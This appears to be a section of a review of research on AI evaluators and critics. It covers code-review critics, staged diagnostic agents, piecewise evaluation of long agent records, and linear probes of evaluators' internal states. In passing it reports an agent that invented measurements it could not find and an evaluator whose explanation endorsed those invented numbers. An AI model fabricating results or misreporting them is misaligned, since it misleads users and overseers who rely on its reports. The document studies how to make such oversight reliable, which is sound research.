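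CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On natural bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The researchers suspect that contractors ranked critiques less consistently when they had no known bug to check against.

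The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug, and the more likely it was to include an invented or trivial one. Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more precise, but on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The team therefore generated 28 critiques for each piece of code and selected the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages with comments}.$$

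A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, so a developer can find more bugs without retraining the critic, but will also get more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help annotators most.

OpenAI later chose precision for the code reviewer it trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, which can search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They weigh the saving from a real bug, $S$, against the cost of checking a comment, $V$, and the extra cost of a false alarm, $F$. If a comment is right with probability $p$, it is worth making when

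$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The reviewer should comment if its confidence is at least 21% for a bug that would waste an hour, or at least 60% for one that would waste only 15 minutes.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful but doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for checks used in training other models. Those checks can be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms.

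An evaluator can find more faults of one kind without becoming more skilled. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), prompting an evaluator to focus on omissions raised its detection rate for them by 11 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms on clean outputs from 20% to 50% and made the evaluator worse at finding contradictions. If 10 of 100 outputs contained an omission and the rest were clean, the evaluator would find about one more omission with this prompt and raise 27 more false alarms.

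Rewards can have the same effect. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that a larger reward for catching wrong answers made a critic approve fewer answers. Its approvals were more often correct, but it also rejected more correct answers. *Sphinx* (2026) rewards a code reviewer for covering the items on a checklist, and penalizes length because longer reviews tend to cover more items.

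### Recall when the faults are known

Recent language models find most of the bugs that people find when reviewing code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) counts a known bug as caught if it is among a model's top five findings. The average share of bugs caught rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. This measure doesn't penalize extra findings, just as a second guess on *VIABLE*'s one-fault replies carries no penalty. Because these are successive general models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on labelled bugs.

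Other work also reports false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pools findings from repeated independent readings and gives a false-positive rate with every recall figure. In *PROBE* (2026), a single plain prompt had high precision but found less than 1% of the bugs that people had fixed across 20 software projects. Running a more elaborate review several times and keeping only recurring findings lets a developer trade recall for precision.

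In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), between 73% and 81% of the errors that a model flagged in mathematical solutions were real, but the test didn't count the errors the model missed, so its recall is unknown.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) comes closer to testing several known faults at once. Its agents repair machine-learning code with 1, 5 or 10 injected bugs, and an evaluator records which bugs they fix. In one project with five bugs, untrained Qwen3.5-9B fixed three in 80 turns but didn't finalise its work. In a project with one bug, a version trained with reinforcement learning found and removed the bug and finished within 12 turns, though it also made an unnecessary edit. These are individual examples, and they measure repair rather than diagnosis, since an agent that rewrites a faulty file may remove a bug without identifying it.

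To isolate the effect of richer supervision, researchers would need to train the same model separately on codes, passages and explanations for the same faulty outputs, keeping the training method and the amount of written reasoning constant. *OmniVerifier-M1* comes closest with its comparison of boxes and explanations, but it measured verdicts on whole images. For *VIABLE*, the test could start with the existing codes, letting Qwen reason before it answers, rewarding each correct code and penalizing each wrong one. If recall rose without a loss of precision, the existing codes would already have contained enough information.

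## Giving the evaluator evidence and a checking procedure

If an evaluator improves without any training when it gets better evidence or a better procedure, a lack of labels was not its only limit. After training barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's scores, Zhao and colleagues tried giving the untrained model both. Their program, VIA-Judge-Agent, takes an evaluator through a fixed series of checks and supplies measurements from the video. With it, the share of one-fault replies in which the untrained model found the fault rose by 3 to 6 percentage points.

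### The four stages of VIA-Judge-Agent

1. The evaluator reads the reply without the video and checks for the two interaction faults, redundancy and truncation.
2. Specialised vision models process the frames. GroundingDINO and SAM2 find and outline objects, and Depth-Anything-3 estimates how far away they are. The program also works out where objects are in three dimensions and tracks them over time.
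3. The evaluator uses this evidence to check for perception, cognition and action faults, and gives each code a verdict and a confidence score.
4. The program returns the two codes with the highest confidence.

In one example, the good answer describes a shoe display stand three metres ahead and shoe racks on both sides. The agent correctly diagnosed the faulty version as P4 (omission) and A1 (safety violation). Stage 2 should make omissions easier to find, because the evaluator can compare the reply with a list of objects in the frames. Zhao and colleagues don't report the agent's accuracy for each code, so it's unclear whether accuracy improved most for omissions.

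### Gains for Qwen3-VL-8B

The table shows the agent's percentage scores on the 20% subset and its lead, in percentage points, over the same model used alone, either untrained ("raw") or trained.

| Measure | Collection | Agent | Lead over raw | Lead over SFT | Lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | WAD | 28.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| | VisAssist | 30.0 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 30.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
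| Two faults, exact set | WAD | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| | VisAssist | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 6.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Two faults, at least one | WAD | 56.8 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| | VisAssist | 48.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 54.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The agent's gains over the raw model in one-fault and at-least-one accuracy are all at least three standard errors by the unpaired formula. Across the three collections, recall on two-fault replies rose from 25.2% to 28.4%. The agent still diagnosed only about 1,085 of 24,446 replies exactly, compared with 901 for the raw model. On one-fault replies, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between raw Qwen and raw GPT-5.4, so using a stronger model helped far more than adding evidence and checks.

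Part of the gain may come from extra guesses. Stage 4 returns two codes, while the raw evaluator may name only one or answer that there is no significant fault. Suppose the raw evaluator named a single code in half its answers and missed the fault in three-quarters of those answers. Adding a random second code would find the fault in one in eleven of these misses, raising overall accuracy by 3.4 points, slightly more than the agent's gain on WAD.

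They also tested the agent with parts removed, on 1,000 one-fault replies from each collection. The full agent averaged 29.8%, compared with 25.9% without the visual tools and 21.1% without the staged procedure. The raw model averaged 24.8% over the three collections in the larger test. The procedure alone therefore added about a point, which is within sampling error, and the visual evidence alone seems to have made the model worse.

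Perhaps a long list of objects and distances distracts an evaluator that has no specific question to answer with it. In the staged procedure, the evaluator checks one group of faults at a time, which may make the same list useful. If the procedure also returned two codes without tools, extra guesses can't explain the 3.9 points that the tools added.

The agent takes 64 to 124 seconds per reply, depending on the length of the video, compared with 13.5 seconds for the raw evaluator. The visual tools account for most of the difference. Diagnosing the subset's 44,446 replies one after another would take the agent 790 to 1,530 hours, compared with 167 for the raw evaluator. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the raw evaluator would improve as much if it used the same time to answer repeatedly and combine its answers.

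### Do the gains for GPT-5.4 hold up?

The agent also improved GPT-5.4 on every measure, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Raw GPT-5.4 has two sets of scores, one from the full benchmark and one from the 20% subset on which the team tested the agent. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Collection | Raw, full benchmark | Raw, subset | Agent, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
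| One fault | WAD | 54.4 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| | VisAssist | 49.6 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 56.9 | 51.8 | 57.7 |
| Two faults, exact set | WAD | 25.2 | 20.5 | 25.2 |
| | VisAssist | 14.7 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 24.2 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
| Two faults, at least one | WAD | 84.4 | 84.0 | 87.9 |
| | VisAssist | 72.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| | VIA-EgoDex | 82.7 | 75.3 | 83.5 |

The agent's average gain over the nine rows is 4.5 points relative to the raw scores on the subset, but only 1.8 points relative to the full-benchmark scores. With the second comparison, the gain in exact-set accuracy shrinks from 8.3 points to 0.9 on VIA-EgoDex and from 4.8 points to almost nothing on WAD.

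Qwen's scores barely differ between the two tests, so the conditions of the GPT-5.4 runs probably changed. If the agent ran under the same conditions as the raw model on the subset, the larger gains are correct. If it ran under the conditions of the full test, most of the improvement in exact diagnoses disappears. Because it is unclear which conditions applied, Qwen's more consistent gains are better evidence.

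They also tested whether the agent's diagnoses led to better replies. Two blind or low-vision people compared pairs of rewritten replies, one based on the agent's feedback and the other on the raw evaluator's. They preferred the agent's version in 27 of 40 comparisons and the evaluator's version in 7, with 6 ties. This is encouraging, but the participants judged how clear, helpful and safe the replies seemed, without checking them against the video.

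### Reading a long record in parts

Records of AI agents at work are difficult to evaluate for a different reason, their length. In TRAIL, the benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, records average about 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for software repair. Models tended to locate errors less accurately in longer records (rank correlation −0.51).

In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) split each record into spans, each of which is one call to a language model or a tool. GPT-5.4 checks every model call for sound reasoning and adherence to instructions, and checks whether every tool call achieved its purpose. It also checks the whole run for faults that appear only across several spans, such as repeating the same search. Another language model call then translates the results into TRAIL's fault categories.

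One run shows why they combined step-by-step checks with checks on the whole run. An agent had to find two measurements in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The step-by-step checks caught the invented numbers and a badly formatted tool call, but missed the agent's poor search and its repeated use of a failing tool. The checks on the whole run caught everything except the formatting error.

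The table compares this method with evaluators on TRAIL. Each cell gives the web research score, then the software repair score, in percent. Category F1 is the average of the fault categories' F1 scores, weighted by how common each category is. The other columns give the share of reported errors with the right span and the share with both the right span and the right category.

| Evaluator | Category F1 | Right span | Right span and category |
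|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, in parts | 54.7 / 69.8 | 82.3 / 86.0 | 61.6 / 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4, whole record at once | 43.4 / 50.4 | 29.2 / 7.0 | 14.6 / 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole record at once | 38.9 / 14.8 | 54.6 / 23.8 | 18.3 / 5.0 |
| AgentCompass, an earlier multi-stage method | 30.9 / 23.2 | 65.7 / 25.0 | 23.9 / 5.1 |

Madvil and colleagues conclude that "evaluation methodology, not model capability, is the bottleneck". Their comparison supports the importance of method, since the same model, GPT-5.4, did much better when it read the record in parts. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the team left the records that didn't fit into GPT-5.4's input (6% of the web research records and 22.6% of the software records) out of its whole-record scores, while the method that works in parts covered every record.

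However, the large gains in finding the right span may have little to do with recognising faults. People marked errors in 383 of the 977 web research spans and 192 of the 1,010 software spans, so an evaluator that flagged every span would be right about 39% and 19% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored well below that when reading whole records, at 29.2% and 7.0%. Something other than poor judgment must have lowered its scores. It may have miscopied the long identifiers that label the spans, or picked a step next to the faulty one. A program that checks one span at a time already knows the identifier, so part of its advantage could come from avoiding these mistakes.

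The right-span score also doesn't count missed faults. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that 81.1% of 143 TRAIL records had more than one faulty span, with an average of 4.0. An evaluator that correctly flagged just one faulty span per record would score 100% while missing about three-quarters of the faulty spans. Category F1 counts missed faults, so its gains of 11 and 19 points are better evidence that working in parts helps an evaluator name faults.

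The claim that model ability isn't the bottleneck goes further than the evidence, because Madvil and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4 inside their framework. Running a weaker model in the same framework would show how much ability still matters. Ability matters a good deal when evaluators are given whole records. Deshpande and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 located 53.5% of errors on web research at high reasoning effort and 33.1% at low effort, while GPT-4.1 located 10.7%.

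TRAIL's labels also limit what any method can achieve. In one run, an agent kept calling a scrolling tool with invalid input. The annotators blamed the tool call in some steps, and in others they blamed the model call that produced the input. They also labelled one skipped search as both "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance", whose definitions are nearly the same.

Even when GPT-5.4 flags the right step, its explanation can be wrong. In the YouTube example, it gave the final answer a failing 2 out of 5 for reasoning, but its explanation in the full record praises the answer and describes the invented numbers as correct. Neither the right-span score nor category F1 would reveal this error.

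### What internal states reveal about comparisons

An evaluator may also have the evidence it needs and still give the wrong answer. Researchers can test for this with linear probes of its internal state. For an internal state $h$, a probe estimates the probability of a label as

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so the evaluator itself doesn't change.

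Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained probes on the internal states of evaluators that choose the better of two answers. They used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. The choices of 50 evaluators agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, but the probes agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the probes' accuracy came from answer length, because picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this test. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

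They also compared a probe to LoRA fine-tuning, using the same 256 human labels for both. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The scores are percentages averaged over four evaluators.

| Test | Evaluator's own choice | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 43.7 | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| JudgeBench | 54.7 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.7 | 59.2 | 75.3 |

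Fine-tuning beat the probe by 11 points on LLMBar and by 16 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, a test of safety preferences. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe was less accurate than the evaluator's own choices. Neither method helped on JudgeBench, where length barely predicts which answer is better.

Mukherjee and Sitaram got a different result when they fine-tuned all the weights of one 24-billion-parameter evaluator on 3,349 labels. Its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, mainly because it got worse on safety, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. They used standard settings without tuning them and don't claim that probes are better than well-tuned training. The probe's success shows that the labels contained useful information even though fine-tuning on them didn't improve the evaluator. The same may be true of *VIABLE*.

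Probes lost their advantage when evaluators scored one answer at a time against a rubric, a task closer to diagnosis. On two sets of answers in Indian languages, the evaluators' scores and the probes' predictions both had a negligible correlation with human scores at best. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted that probes wouldn't help here, because there is no second answer whose length or position could mislead the evaluator. But since both methods performed so badly, the test is weak evidence of how well probes would work on a rubric that the evaluators could apply.

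### What internal states reveal about failed runs

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to records of failed agent runs from the Who&When benchmark. The probes score every step in a run, and the highest-scoring step is the predicted cause of the failure. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right in 47.6% of the shorter runs and 28.6% of the longer ones, while the best of three prompting methods for the same model was right in 14.3% and 7.1%.

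The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but that is only one interpretation. The probes learned from labelled failures and the prompted models didn't, so the probes may have learned the task from the labels rather than uncovered an answer the model already had. Fine-tuning the models on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include that.

The tests also seem to have been very small, since the reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/63 for the shorter runs and 1/28 for the longer ones. The researchers trained a probe at two places in every layer and don't explain how they chose which probe to report. If they picked the one that did best on the test runs, the scores are too high.

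They also don't compare the probes with rules that ignore a run's content. Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the first step is right in 16% of the shorter runs, and always picking the last is right in 12% of the longer ones. The probes beat these rules, but several of the prompted models don't.

Zheng and colleagues developed a method called grafting to make a model use the information in its internal states. They used training examples to find attention heads, small components of the model, that tend to focus on the faulty step. They also found heads that strongly influence the model's answer. On a new run, the program picks a step by a vote among the first group of heads, then alters the output of the second group to favour that step. Models named the right step more often with grafting than with the best prompt in all 14 combinations of model and test set, although Qwen2.5-7B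 improved only from two correct answers to three on the longer runs. In three combinations, grafting made models worse at naming the agent responsible.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra found the faulty step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the longer ones. Both of these larger models did better than every probe and graft of the smaller models on the same runs, so access to internal states didn't make up for the smaller models' more limited ability.

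Internal states may be more useful for detecting that a run has failed than for locating the cause. Naagarajan and Streif used the distance between an agent's internal states and those in its successful runs as a warning score, which required no labelled failures. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. Internal states scored 0.79 on customer service tasks, compared with 0.64 for the length of the record and 0.43 for a prompted evaluator. At picking the faulty step, the same method did worse than always choosing the last step on three of the five test sets.

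### From one answer to a set of faults

None of these tasks required a probe to identify several faults. Choosing between two answers requires a single yes-or-no decision, and Who&When has one labelled step per run, so the probe can pick the step with the highest score. Predicting a set of fault codes would require a separate probe and threshold for each code, like the separate outputs of a BERT classifier.

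A probe for unsafe advice might work well even if the probe for omissions fails, because the evidence for an omission may never have reached the model's internal states. A good result on pairs of answers is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has detected both the missing seating area and the false assurance that the path is safe.

Testing this on Qwen3-VL-8B would take fairly little compute. If the 10,000 training examples have the same mix of one-fault and two-fault replies as the whole benchmark, they contain an average of about 1,290 examples of each code, five times as many labels as Mukherjee and Sitaram used in their smaller comparison. If the probes found many more faults than the trained evaluator without more false alarms, the information was available and the training or the written list failed to use it. If they found no more, the model may not have extracted the evidence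 from the video, although a linear probe could also miss information stored in a more complicated form.

The test would also need to include natural faults, because the linear probe in Xu and Gao's audit was far less accurate on them than on injected faults.
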